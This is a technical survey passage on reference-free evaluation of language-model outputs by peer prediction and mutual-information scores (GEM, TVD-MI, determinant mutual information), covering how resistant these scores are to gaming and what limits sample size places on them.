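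In the earlier example of two reviewers, answering "same paper" whenever the verdicts match scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, which equals their TVD-MI.

Robertson and Koyejo's prompt offers three answers: "significant gain", "little gain" and "no gain". To turn these into a yes or no, someone has to decide which one "little gain" counts as. Either choice gives a valid lower bound if it is made before seeing which produces the better score, but the two bounds may differ.

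The score also depends on which papers are used to make the shuffled pairs. If they range from protein folding to speech recognition, the model can recognise most real pairs by subject alone, and a review that only names the subject will score well. Shuffling among papers on the same subject would make that shortcut less useful, much as the abstract does in GEM-S.

### Youden's J and Cohen's kappa

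TVD-MI's estimate uses a formula that William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests. Youden's J is the share of sick patients that a test detects plus the share of healthy patients that it clears, minus one. It doesn't depend on how common the disease is, and likewise TVD-MI's estimate doesn't depend on the mix of real and shuffled pairs. If 900 of 1,000 pairs were shuffled, a model that always answered "different sources" would be right 90% of the time, but its J would be zero.

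An appendix to Robertson and Koyejo's paper equates TVD-MI with half of J when the two kinds of pair are equally common. That formula is correct for the TVD-MI between the model's answer and the pair's true type, but the lower bound on the information that two texts share is J itself.

Cohen's κ, which measured agreement between judges and human graders in the previous section, is also related to TVD-MI. If p_o is how often two people's labels match and p_e is how often they would match by chance, then

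$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

For the two reviewers, κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The numerator is the gap in probability for the event "the labels match", so TVD-MI must be at least κ(1 − p_e). Here this bound is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, which equals TVD-MI because there are only two possible verdicts. With more categories, TVD-MI can be larger than the bound. Robertson and Koyejo's main text reverses this relationship and gives TVD-MI as the lower bound. Their appendix derives the correct direction, but with an extra factor of one half that makes the bound weaker.

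The contrarian reviewer, who always reports the opposite of a real opinion, has a kappa of −0.60, while TVD-MI stays at 0.30. Kappa also requires identical labels, so unlike TVD-MI it cannot be used to compare whole texts.

### Estimating the missing scores

The number of comparisons grows quickly when each output is compared with all the others. Robertson and Koyejo gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 sets of instructions, such as to summarise faithfully or to change facts. Comparing every pair of 30 such agents in both orders takes 870 evaluations for each document. In *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, Robertson (2025) looked for a way to estimate many of the scores instead of computing them all.

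The method borrows from item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. In the Rasch model, a standard version of the theory, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. Robertson found that TVD-MI scores roughly follow the same subtraction without any conversion to log-odds:

$$s_{ij}\approx\theta_i-b_j$$

The score s_ij is agent i's average TVD-MI with the other agents on document j. Ability, θ_i, is the agent's general tendency to share information with the others, not its correctness. Difficulty, b_j, is high when the agents' outputs on a document have little in common. If the formula holds, the gap between two agents' scores is the same on every document. Suppose agent A scores 0.5 and agent B scores 0.3 on one document. If A scores 0.4 on another, B should score about 0.2 there, so B's score can be estimated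 without computing it directly.

Robertson tested this with 30 agents and 200 summaries of medical articles. Using only a third of the scores, the method produced almost the same ranking of the agents as the fuller data, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.98 for translation and 0.95 for peer review.

Computing only a third of the scores may save less than two-thirds of the model calls, because each score averages comparisons with all 29 other agents. Scoring 10 of the 30 agents on a document would still require 245 of the 435 possible pairs, or 56%, unless each average also used fewer peers.

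Robertson also argues that converting the scores to log-odds, as the Rasch model does, distorts them. The gap between two agents typically changed by 0.08 to 0.15 from one document to another in the raw scores, and by 0.44 to 0.59 after conversion. But the conversion stretches the whole scale, which accounts for part of the increase. The two versions were almost equally accurate at predicting scores that the method hadn't used, with typical errors of 0.121 and 0.123, so the subtraction seems to matter more than the choice of scale.

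Robertson confusingly describes the evaluator model as deciding whether two responses come from the same agent. The data come from the earlier experiments with Koyejo, in which the model was prompted to judge whether the responses shared a task or source. Testing for the same agent would measure something different, because it would reward a recognisable style.

### Access, cost and assumptions

| | GPPM | GEM | GEM-S | TVD-MI |
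|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the example used above | −170 | 30 nats | 12 nats | 0.75 |
| Texts needed besides the candidate | peer answer | peer answer | peer answer and synopsis | peer answer and answers about other sources |
| What the evaluator model must provide | token probabilities | token probabilities | token probabilities | a final label |
| Evaluator runs | one per pair | one per pair, plus one per peer answer | one per pair, plus one per peer answer | one per real or shuffled pair |

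The methods that use token probabilities need a model's probabilities for a text that the model didn't write. Robertson and Koyejo point out that companies selling access to models don't consistently provide these. Xu and colleagues used Llama, whose weights anyone can download. TVD-MI works with any model that can answer a question, including one whose weights aren't public.

GEM can still run with little computing power. The 8-billion-parameter Llama fits on a single modest data-centre chip, and the evaluator scores each peer answer without a candidate only once, then reuses that score for every candidate. The rewriting adds a call to a stronger model for every text. Robertson and Koyejo object that this extra step makes it harder to analyse how someone might manipulate the score. For their own method, they found GPT-4o-mini about five times cheaper to run than a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

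The methods also differ in what they assume about the evaluator model. The theoretical guarantee for GEM requires the model's predictions to be close to the true distribution of peer answers, whatever the candidate wrote. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. TVD-MI's lower bound holds even for a poor evaluator model, but a low score could then mean either that the two texts share little information or that the model failed to detect what they share.

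Both approaches also pick up connections that don't come from the source, which are likely if one model wrote both reviews.

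## Why should distorting a truthful answer lower its score?

Shared information is useful as a score only if people and models can't raise it by making their answers worse. The argument that they can't comes from peer prediction, research on paying people for reports that nobody can check. Its theorems concern people who choose their reports to maximize their pay. An evaluator who only wants to compare outputs needs a weaker guarantee, that distorting an answer won't raise its score on average.

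### Paying for a good prediction

The simplest way to use a peer's report is to pay people for agreeing with it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, explained why this fails. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied. If her pay depends on matching the next buyer's report, she will report a good experience.

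In one worked example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. After a buyer has a good experience, the chance that another buyer also has one is 71%. After a bad experience, that chance is still 54%, so a buyer paid for agreeing with another buyer should always report "good".

Miller and colleagues proposed turning each report into a prediction. If the buyer reports "bad", the payment system predicts a 54% chance that another buyer reports "good". If she reports "good", it predicts 71%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the other buyer's actual report. After a bad experience, her expected scores are:

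$$\text{report "bad": } 0.54\ln 0.54+0.46\ln 0.46=-0.69$$
$$\text{report "good": } 0.54\ln 0.71+0.46\ln 0.29=-0.75$$

Honesty earns a higher score because a logarithmic score is highest, on average, when the prediction matches the true probabilities. GPPM applies the same principle to texts, using a language model to make the prediction. The difference of 0.06 is small, but the system can multiply all the scores by a constant to make honesty worth the effort, and add another constant so that nobody has to pay.

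This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest. But it is also an equilibrium for all buyers to report "good" whatever happened. Each then scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while a buyer who reported "bad" instead would score −0.62. These useless reports score higher than honest ones, which average −0.63.

### Answers that are more common than people predict

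Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) removes the advantage of popular answers in another way. As *Game of Duels* (2019) describes the method, respondents choose an answer and predict how often their peers will choose each one. The method gives high scores to answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted.

The buyer example shows why this can favour an honest minority. A buyer with a bad experience expects 46% of the others to have had one too. But she knows that buyers with good experiences will predict only 29%, so she expects the average prediction to be about 37%. She therefore expects "bad" to be more common than predicted, and "good" less common.

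The method works without advance knowledge of how experiences depend on quality, but people have to make predictions. Its original proof also assumes an infinite number of respondents, which Kong and Schoenebeck call its biggest limitation.

### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck showed that both methods fit one framework, in which the payment estimates the information that two people's reports share. For the buyers, this means subtracting the score of a prediction made without the first buyer's report. Honest buyers then earn about 0.015 nats on average. If everyone always says "good", they earn zero, because each report is known in advance and adds no information.

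In this framework, honest reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning it maximises a person's expected payment whatever the others do. This is a stronger property than being an equilibrium. If an honest person starts distorting their reports, nobody else's expected payment rises either.

Kong and Schoenebeck admit that the basic scheme involves some "wishful thinking", because the payment depends on the full joint distribution of reports, but each person supplies only single reports. With many similar questions, a payment system can estimate the distribution by counting. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a version for yes-or-no questions that pays for the correlation between two people's answers.

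### The data processing inequality

All these results depend on one theorem about garbling. A garbling M replaces a report x with a report x′ with probability M(x′ | x), which depends on nothing except x. The data processing inequality says that this can't increase any f-mutual information:

$$I_f(M(X);Y)\le I_f(X;Y)$$

To see why, let r(x,y) = p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)), which is how many times more often x and y occur together than they would under independence. After garbling, each new ratio is a weighted average of old ones:

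$$r'(x',y)=\sum_x w(x\mid x')\,r(x,y),\qquad w(x\mid x')=\frac{p(x)\,M(x'\mid x)}{p(x')}$$

The weight w(x | x′) is the share of x′ reports that started out as x. Because f is convex, its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Therefore

$$\sum_{x',y}p(x')p(y)\,f(r'(x',y))\;\le\;\sum_{x',y}p(x')p(y)\sum_x w(x\mid x')\,f(r(x,y))=\sum_{x,y}p(x)p(y)\,f(r(x,y))$$

The left side is the information after garbling and the right side is the information before it. The final equality holds because the probabilities M(x′ | x) add up to one for each x.

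Suppose reviewer X, who agreed with reviewer Y on 80% of papers, replaces a random half of their own verdicts with coin tosses. The reviewers now agree on 65%. TVD-MI falls by half, from 0.30 to 0.15, and Shannon information falls by about three quarters, from 0.19 nats to about 0.05. Shannon information falls more because it is roughly proportional to the square of the differences from independence when two quantities are only weakly related.

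The same calculation applies to a reviewer who reads only half the papers and guesses the rest. Kong and Schoenebeck proved that, for measures with a suitable convexity property, such a reviewer does best by reading either everything or nothing. Suppose the effort of reading everything is equivalent to 0.10 under TVD-MI. After subtracting effort, reading everything leaves 0.20, while reading half leaves 0.10. If the effort were equivalent to 0.40, the reviewer would do better not to read at all, so the payment must be large enough to make up for the work.

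The inequality applies to average scores. If the reviewers disagree on a paper, a coin toss that changes X's verdict may produce a match and raise the score for that paper. A high score for a single output is therefore weak evidence that nobody distorted it.

### Blackwell's ordering and GEM's guarantee

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell used garbling to compare sources of information. He counted one source as at least as informative as another if garbling the first source's reports could produce the second's. Reviewer X is therefore at least as informative as the version of X who tosses coins. By the data processing inequality, X also shares at least as much information with any peer as the coin-tossing version does, provided that the coin tosses are independent of the peer's report.

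Blackwell's ordering ranks two referees only if one could have produced the other's reviews by garbling their own, so many pairs have no order. If one referee checks only proofs and another checks only experiments, neither can reproduce the other's reviews. A mutual information score will still put one above the other, but which one ranks higher may depend on whether the peer cares more about proofs or experiments.

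Xu and colleagues use this ordering in their Proposition 3.1, the theoretical guarantee for GEM. Suppose candidate H is more informative than candidate L in Blackwell's sense. Suppose also that the evaluator model's predictions, given any answer from H, are within ε nats of the true probabilities of peer answers. The distance here is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With an unlimited number of tasks, the estimated scores then satisfy

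$$\hat I(X_H;Y)\ge \hat I(X_L;Y)-\varepsilon$$

GEM's baseline is the same for both candidates, so it cancels out. The evaluator's errors can lower H's score by at most ε on average. They can't raise L's average score, because under a logarithmic score no predictions can do better on average than the true probabilities. H's answers contain at least as much true information as L's, so L's average score can exceed H's by at most ε.

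ε can be large for long texts because errors add up over tokens. An average error of 0.1 nats per token over a 150-token list gives an ε of 15 nats. With the larger Llama as evaluator, the 20 models that Xu and colleagues tested scored between 14.7 and 25.8, a range of only 11 nats. At that level of error, the proposition doesn't rule out the least informative model coming first. The proposition doesn't guarantee that errors affect all candidates alike, but in practice some probably do, which would help explain why two sizes of Llama ranked the models similarly.

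The proposition also measures error incorrectly. KL divergence isn't symmetric, and the proposition puts the two distributions in the opposite order from the proof. Suppose 1% of peers make a certain complaint, but the evaluator gives it a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The divergence is about 0.01 nats in the proposition's order and about 2.25 nats in the proof's. The guarantee is valid with the proof's order, which penalises an evaluator for treating things that people do write as almost impossible.

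### What the theorems leave out

The data processing inequality covers people who alter a report using only the report itself. It doesn't cover a reviewer who goes back to the paper for more details or tries to guess what the other referee will mention. Robertson and Koyejo told some of their language model agents to distort facts, but those agents wrote directly from the source. Their output could contain details that an honest summary would have omitted, so the theorem alone can't show that the distorted output should score lower.

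Garbling must also use private randomness. If both reviewers ignore the papers and follow the same series of coin tosses, they will always agree. TVD-MI then rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and Shannon information from 0.19 to 0.69 nats, although the verdicts contain no information about the papers. A shared code or formatting habit could have the same effect.

A separate assumption is that the two answers are independent once the task is fixed. This rules out referees who have discussed the paper, and it rules out models that learned the same mistake from the same training data. If it holds, the data processing inequality also gives

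$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;W)$$

where W is the task. Two answers can't share more information than either contains about the task, and they will often share less. Suppose half the papers deserve acceptance, and each reviewer independently misjudges 11.3% of each kind. They will agree on 80% of papers and share 0.19 nats, but each reviewer's verdicts contain 0.34 nats about which papers deserve acceptance.

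The theorems compare true amounts of information, while an evaluator model only estimates them. A garbling may remove information and still raise the estimate if the rewritten text makes the remaining information easier for the model to detect. TVD-MI's lower bound doesn't prevent this, because two estimates can both be below their true values and still be in the wrong order.

### When people disagree about the odds

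The method of Miller and colleagues also assumes a common prior, in which everyone starts with the same beliefs about products and about how other buyers will experience them. Suppose a buyer has a bad experience but is unusually confident in the seller, and still thinks there is a 70% chance that the next buyer will report "good". She expects to score −0.66 if she reports honestly and −0.61 if she lies. Lying scores better because the system's prediction of the next report is closer to her own beliefs if she reports "good" than if she reports "bad".

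Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this assumption by counting reports over many similar questions. That isn't possible with long texts, so methods based on language models need another way to deal with differing beliefs. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) offer one in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, where they score a model's answer by how much it helps other models, called experts, predict the remaining participants' answers. They prove that if everyone has the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

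A second theorem allows different priors, provided that everyone's prior is an independent draw from one population of possible priors. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain more than ε by lying. The intuition is that a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs is unlikely to work on a large and varied group. For n participants and m experts, the theorem holds with probability 1 − δ if

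$$m,n\ \ge\ \frac{16\,(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\,\log\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right)$$

I₀ is the largest absolute pointwise mutual information that any prior assigns to a pair of answers. L₀ is the largest difference between the log-probabilities that two priors give to the same answer, and |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. Both I₀ and L₀ must be finite. Qiu and colleagues say this holds if, for example, everyone gives every option in a multiple-choice question at least a 1% chance.

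The required number of participants and experts is finite but can be large. If I₀ and L₀ are both 2 nats, there are four possible answers, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the formula gives about 3,100 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it gives more than three million of each. The proof also refers to an ε² term, which would make these numbers larger. Qiu and colleagues used only four participants in their training experiment, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which are hardly independent draws from a varied population.

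The theorem applies to a slight variant of the basic algorithm that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. No ordinary experiment could attain the theorem's numerical guarantee, so it is best treated as a reason to expect that variety helps. It also no longer guarantees that honesty scores higher than every other equilibrium.

### Truth and its mirror image

If truthful reporting is a best response, no other report scores higher, but another may score the same. For example, a reviewer who consistently swaps "accept" and "reject" can score as well as a truthful one, because the swap loses no information.

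Kong and Schoenebeck proved that no truthful payment system can pay more for honest reports than for consistently relabelled ones unless it has prior information about how reports relate to what people observe. If everyone swaps the labels, the reports look exactly like honest reports from a world in which good and bad papers have changed places. Without that information, the system can at most pay more for honesty than for every other kind of distortion.

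Schoenebeck and Yu (2020) call this property strong truthfulness and achieve it approximately for questions with a finite set of answers. Some earlier methods guaranteed only informed truthfulness, where honest reports score higher than reports that ignore the evidence but may tie with other distorted reports.

TVD-MI allows more of these ties than Shannon's measure does. Suppose X rates a quarter of the papers "strong accept" and a quarter "weak accept", and rejects the rest, while Y accepts 90%, 70% and 20% of these groups, respectively. If X reports both kinds of acceptance as "accept", Shannon information falls from 0.21 to 0.19 nats, but TVD-MI remains 0.30. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof that a distortion strictly lowers the score requires f to be strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight segments, but the graph for total variation consists of two straight lines.

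### Fixed and reoptimised rules

Someone who knows what the labels mean can penalise a swap by choosing a scoring rule in advance. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, illustrates this with two workers who both see the same fair coin toss and report it. A critic chooses a rule c that gives each pair of reports a 0 or a 1. The payoff depends on how much more often real pairs get a 1 than shuffled pairs do:

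$$u=1+\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb E_{\text{real}}[c]-\mathbb E_{\text{shuffled}}[c]\bigr)$$

Suppose the rule gives 1 when the reports match and 0 otherwise. Honest reports match in every real pair and in half the shuffled pairs, so the score is 1 + ½(1 − ½) = 5/4. If the first worker starts reporting the opposite of each toss, real pairs never match while shuffled pairs still match half the time, and the score falls to 1 + ½(0 − ½) = 3/4.

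A critic who can choose a new rule after seeing the new reports will give a 1 when the two reports in a pair differ. Real pairs now always differ and shuffled pairs differ half the time, so the payoff returns to 5/4. The swap destroyed no information. The payoff had fallen only because the critic kept a rule that no longer suited the reports. Schoenebeck and Yu's method corresponds to the reoptimised rule in Robertson's comparison.

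Even the fixed rule doesn't detect a swap by both workers, since their reports match again and the payoff is 5/4. Choosing a rule in advance also uses outside knowledge about which reports belong together, which a language model has from learning what words mean. GEM and TVD-MI don't retrain the evaluator for each candidate, so a contrarian review could lose points that it would keep under exact mutual information. But a review that praises the experiments another referee condemned still mentions the same experiments, and a model checking for a shared source may score the review higher for that.

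### The claim that nothing else resists gaming

In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Robertson and Koyejo called f-mutual information measures "the unique gaming resistant mechanisms under natural conditions". One of these conditions restricts payments to a particular function of the reports' probabilities, so the claim didn't cover every payment system. Kong and Schoenebeck had already described a second family, based on Bregman mutual information, in which telling the truth is also a dominant strategy.

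The guarantee is narrower in the published version, covering only changes made to a finished report without shared randomness. The paper also acknowledges that an agent could raise its score by adding details from the source just to overlap with other answers. It still says that honest reporting is the only way to reach the maximum when f is strictly convex. That can't be right for Shannon's measure, under which the contrarian reviewer scores the same 0.19 nats as the honest one.

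## How much shared information can a limited sample prove?

The data processing inequality applies to the true information that two people's reports share, but an evaluator has only a sample of reports. Suppose reviewer X, who agrees with reviewer Y on 80% of papers, adds a random ten-digit number to each verdict. This is a garbling, so it can't increase the true information. But each of X's reports now occurs only once in the sample, alongside a single verdict from Y, so if an evaluator estimates information by counting, X's reports appear to predict Y's perfectly. The Shannon estimate rises from 0.19 to 0.69 nats, and the TVD-MI estimate from 0.30 to 0.50.

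One remedy is to report only a lower bound that the true information almost certainly exceeds. Another is to use an estimate that may be off for any one sample but equals the true value on average.

### Shannon information and the size of the sample

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied lower bounds that hold with 99% probability, whatever distribution the reports come from. They proved that with N independent pairs of reports, where N is at least 50, any such bound B will almost always (with at least 96% probability) satisfy

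$$B\le 2\ln N+5$$

A sample of 1,000 pairs can prove at most 18.8 nats of shared information. Raising that limit by one nat takes about 65% more pairs, and raising it to 100 nats would take about 4 × 10²⁰ pairs.

Two reports can't share more information than either contains, so proving that they share a lot requires proving that people choose from an enormous number of possible reports. But a sample of 1,000 different reports looks much the same whether there are 40 million possibilities or 40 trillion.

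This result contradicted a theorem that far smaller samples were enough for MINE, a popular neural network method. McAllester and Stratos traced the claim to an error in the theorem's proof.

The ceiling applies only to methods with a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos also proposed a method without one, which estimates two entropies separately and subtracts them. GEM subtracts log-probabilities in a similar way, so its scores can exceed the ceiling but can also be too high. On 600 pairs of reviews, Claude 3 Opus averaged 25.8 nats under GEM. No method that works for every distribution could reliably certify more than 17.8 nats from that many pairs.

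### A simpler distribution that looks the same

Robertson and Koyejo extended this result to other f-mutual information measures. Their Theorem 3.3 concerns lower bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ and depend only on how often reports recur in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k, such a bound can't exceed

$$I_{\max}(M)=\frac{1}{M}f(M)+\Bigl(1-\frac1M\Bigr)f(0),\qquad M=2kN^2$$

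Two people share this much information if they always give the same report, chosen from M equally likely ones. A larger k makes the statement more certain but raises the ceiling.

With N = 1,000 and k = 20, the proof works as follows:

1. Rank all possible pairs of reports from most to least common, and leave the top 20 million unchanged.
2. Add up the probability of all the other pairs and spread it evenly over 20 million of them. The new distribution has at most 40 million possible pairs, which limits its information to I_max(40 million).
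3. In both distributions, every pair outside the top 20 million has a probability of at most one in 20 million. There are 499,500 ways to choose two of the 1,000 draws, so the chance that any of these rare pairs occurs twice is at most 2.5%.
4. If none does, counting can't show which distribution produced the sample. A bound that has to be valid for the simpler distribution therefore can't exceed that distribution's information.

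The ceiling for Shannon information is ln(40,000,000), or about 17.5 nats. For total variation, it is 1 − 1/40,000,000, which is almost the maximum of 1.

The last step of the published proof has a gap. Two samples with no repeated rare pairs can still differ in how often one person's report recurs alongside different reports from the other person. Choosing the replacement pairs at random, in proportion to their original probabilities, closes the gap. The argument then also covers methods that use the content of the reports instead of just counting them.

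### What a ceiling near 1 leaves open

Robertson and Koyejo give this contrast as a reason to use TVD-MI. But a high ceiling doesn't guarantee that some method can reach it. For a sample of just two pairs, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.994, which nobody could certify from so little data. If every review in a sample is unique, counting can't certify any information, because a sample of unrelated reviews would look the same.

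An evaluator model can do better because it reads the reviews. If the model and its prompt are fixed in advance, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In the earlier example, the model correctly identified 90% of real pairs and 85% of shuffled pairs, for a score of 0.75. If those rates came from 1,000 independent pairs of each kind, Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower bound on TVD-MI of about 0.70 with 95% confidence. With 100 pairs of each kind, the bound would be about 0.58.

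The same recognition rates also imply at least 1.4 nats of Shannon information, before allowing for sampling error. A limited sample can therefore certify small amounts of Shannon information, but large amounts are difficult to certify.

TVD-MI avoids large values by having a maximum of 1, but this makes it less able to separate good answers from excellent ones. The following table shows both measures when two people always give the same report:

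| Equally likely reports | TVD-MI | Shannon information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 13.8 |

If articles fall evenly into 100 topics, two summaries that only name the topic can score 0.99. Summaries detailed enough to identify one article in a million score less than 0.01 higher, a difference too small to detect reliably with 1,000 pairs.

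Robertson and Koyejo's peer review experiment may be an example of this. When GPT-4o-mini was told to take very brief notes, its reviews averaged 0.894, compared with 0.901 for its faithful reviews.

### Estimates that are right on average

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true value. Paying people by an unbiased estimate of mutual information preserves the guarantee against garbling even when the sample is tiny, because people who maximise their expected pay care only about the average.

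In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) investigated which measures of shared information can be estimated without bias from a fixed number of samples. They use "mutual information" for any measure that is zero for independent reports and that neither person can raise by garbling their reports. The probability of seeing a particular sequence of k pairs of reports is a product of k probabilities, so the average of any score computed from k pairs is a polynomial of degree at most k in those probabilities. Shannon's measure contains a logarithm and TVD-MI contains absolute values, so neither is a polynomial, and neither has an unbiased estimator for a fixed sample size.

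Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that does. It uses the determinant of the table of joint probabilities, which for the two reviewers is:

| | Y accepts | Y rejects |
|---|---|---|
| X accepts | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| X rejects | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. Here it is 0.40 × 0.40 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.15. If the verdicts were unrelated, it would be zero. Kong's measure, determinant mutual information, is the determinant without its sign, but the payments use its square. Aznag and colleagues multiply the square by 16 so that its maximum is 1:

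$$16\,(\det)^2=16\times0.15^2=0.36$$

Garbling X's verdicts multiplies the table by a second table, whose determinant is always between −1 and 1. If X replaces a random half of the verdicts with coin tosses, the second table's determinant is 0.5, so the reviewers' determinant falls to 0.075 and the score to 0.09. If X reverses every verdict, the reviewers' determinant becomes −0.15, which gives the same score as honest reporting.

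For binary verdicts, this score is four times the square of TVD-MI. Squaring removes the absolute values, which makes an unbiased estimator possible.

### Why it takes four pairs

Aznag and colleagues proved that no useful measure of this kind has an unbiased estimator with three or fewer pairs of reports. The measure can't be negative, because a reviewer can always get zero by ignoring the papers. For binary reports, it must also be zero whenever the determinant is zero. A polynomial that is zero there and never negative must have the determinant squared as a factor. Each term of the squared determinant is a product of four probabilities, so an unbiased estimate needs at least four pairs.

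With four or five pairs of binary reports, the squared determinant is the only possible measure, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six pairs, other measures also work, including one that gives higher scores when reviewers accept and reject unequal numbers of papers.

For four papers, their best estimator has only three possible values:

| Verdicts on four papers | Score |
|---|---|
| X accepts two, and Y agrees on all four or disagrees on all four | 8/3 |
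| Each of the four combinations of verdicts occurs once | −4/3 |
| Anything else | 0 |

For the two reviewers, the average score is exactly 0.36, but about 81% of samples score zero. The average of 100 samples would typically still be off by about 0.10. So although an unbiased score protects incentives, a small sample is not a good way to judge a reviewer.

The three-pair result also applies to TVD-MI scores from a fixed evaluator model. Two pairs of reports are enough to estimate the model's expected score without bias, because they can supply both a real pair and a shuffled one. Complete protection requires more than two pairs, so some garblings must be able to raise the score. For example, if the evaluator checks for matching verdicts but X's honest verdicts disagree with Y's more often than chance, X can raise the score by reversing every verdict.

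### Reviewers who see the whole batch

The guarantee for the determinant measure assumes that each person applies one reporting rule separately to every paper. Real reviewers may look at all their papers before reporting, perhaps to avoid rejecting every one. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) proved that honesty is still a best response for such a reviewer if the other reviewers each apply one rule throughout.

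Kong's original payment rule can pay reviewers more for following a shared pattern than for reporting honestly. Suppose two reviewers ignore four papers and both report "accept, reject, accept, reject". The rule splits the papers into two batches, counts the pairs of verdicts in each batch in a 2×2 matrix, and multiplies the two determinants. Both reviewers receive 1. Honest reviewers who always agreed and accepted half of all papers would average only 1/4.

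### More than two possible reports

The determinant measure becomes harder to use as the number of possible reports grows. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proved that if both people have n possible reports, any useful measure with an unbiased estimator needs at least 2n pairs. Ratings from one to five stars therefore need at least ten pairs. If one person gives star ratings and the other answers yes or no, the person with more options must receive zero on average, whatever they observe.

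The determinant can also miss real connections. Kong gives this example, to which the labels are an addition:

| | Y accepts | Y rejects | Y is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X accepts | 3/18 | 1/18 | 2/18 |
| X rejects | 1/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |
| X is unsure | 2/18 | 2/18 | 2/18 |

When both reviewers reach a verdict, they agree three times out of four. TVD-MI is 0.11 and Shannon information is 0.06 nats, but the determinant is zero because the bottom row is the average of the other two.

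Free text is harder still, because rewriting a review can change the number of possible reports. Kong proved that if garbling is allowed to change that number, every measure with an unbiased estimator for a fixed sample size is zero for all distributions. The central proofs have been checked by computer.

### Letting the sample size vary

Aznag and colleagues avoid some of these limits by letting the number of pairs depend on the reports. The simplest way to reduce that number is to stop once the result is certain. If the first three papers receive the same pair of verdicts, the four-paper score will be zero whatever verdicts the fourth receives. Stopping early reduces the average number of papers from four to at most 3.75.

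They use the saving to run a less variable five-paper version a quarter of the time, which keeps the average at four or below. (The theorem's wording reverses these odds, but its proof has them right.)

Another method, the collision estimator, can detect any dependence between two people's reports. It goes through papers until X repeats the report X gave on the first one. The score gains 1 if Y's reports on the first and last papers match, and loses 1 if Y's reports on the first two papers match. For the two reviewers, the score averages 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If X has n possible reports, the method takes n + 1 papers on average. It protects only against garbling by X, so Y needs a separate payment.

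A faster version needs only three papers on average, however many reports are possible. It stops after two papers unless each person gives the same report on both. If they do, it continues until X gives their repeated report again, and the payment rises with the number of extra papers. X can exploit this by avoiding that report for as long as the money is worth the work.

Neither version works well for whole reviews. X may never write the same review twice, so the slower version would never finish, and the faster one would almost always stop after two papers with a score of zero. An evaluator could first sort the reviews into a few categories, but would lose any information the categories leave out.

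## What takes the place of the missing reference answer?

Without a reference answer, an evaluator still has to compare an output with something, such as a peer answer, the source, the evaluator model's own standard for a good answer, or another output from the model being evaluated. The score then depends on the quality of that substitute.

### What "reference-free" means

*Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a survey (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025), uses "reference-free" in its usual sense, for metrics that need no gold-standard text written by people. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) uses the term more narrowly, for metrics that use only the source and the output. GEM fits the first definition but not the second, because it also needs a peer answer. Xu and colleagues call that peer answer a "reference",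 but stress that it can be of ordinary quality.

In their comparison of methods, Robertson and Koyejo list GPPM and TVD-MI as reference-free, but not GEM. GPPM and GEM take the same inputs, and TVD-MI also needs peer answers, so the inputs don't explain why GEM is classified differently.

Robertson and Koyejo's experiments also include an LLM judge "with reference" and one "without reference". The only difference is that the first judge's prompt includes the user's question, which contains the source. Neither judge sees an approved answer. When they conclude that judges need references to be competitive, they mean that a judge comparing two summaries needs to see the article. They didn't test a judge with an expert's answer, the kind of judge that did best in the experiments of Krumdick and colleagues.

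### Why GEM needs human reviewers

Xu and colleagues warn that their method, GEM, requires peer answers with original human content. If every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GEM might unfairly rank GPT-4o first, because GPT-4o would be good at predicting the points it usually makes. This probably didn't affect their own results, since reviewers wrote most of the ICLR 2023 reviews before ChatGPT was released. But Xu and colleagues plan to update the benchmark with new reviews every year, and later reviews are more likely to come from a model.

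Robertson and Koyejo's experiments come close to the situation in the warning, because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the agents' answers and also decided which pairs shared a source. Human-written summaries of news articles averaged 0.636 under TVD-MI, while GPT-4o-mini's faithful summaries averaged 0.702. For peer reviews, the scores were 0.818 and 0.901. The human texts may have scored lower because they contained fewer details or because they were less like GPT-4o-mini's writing, and a score based on GPT-4o-mini peers can't distinguish between these explanations.

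### How similar are different models?

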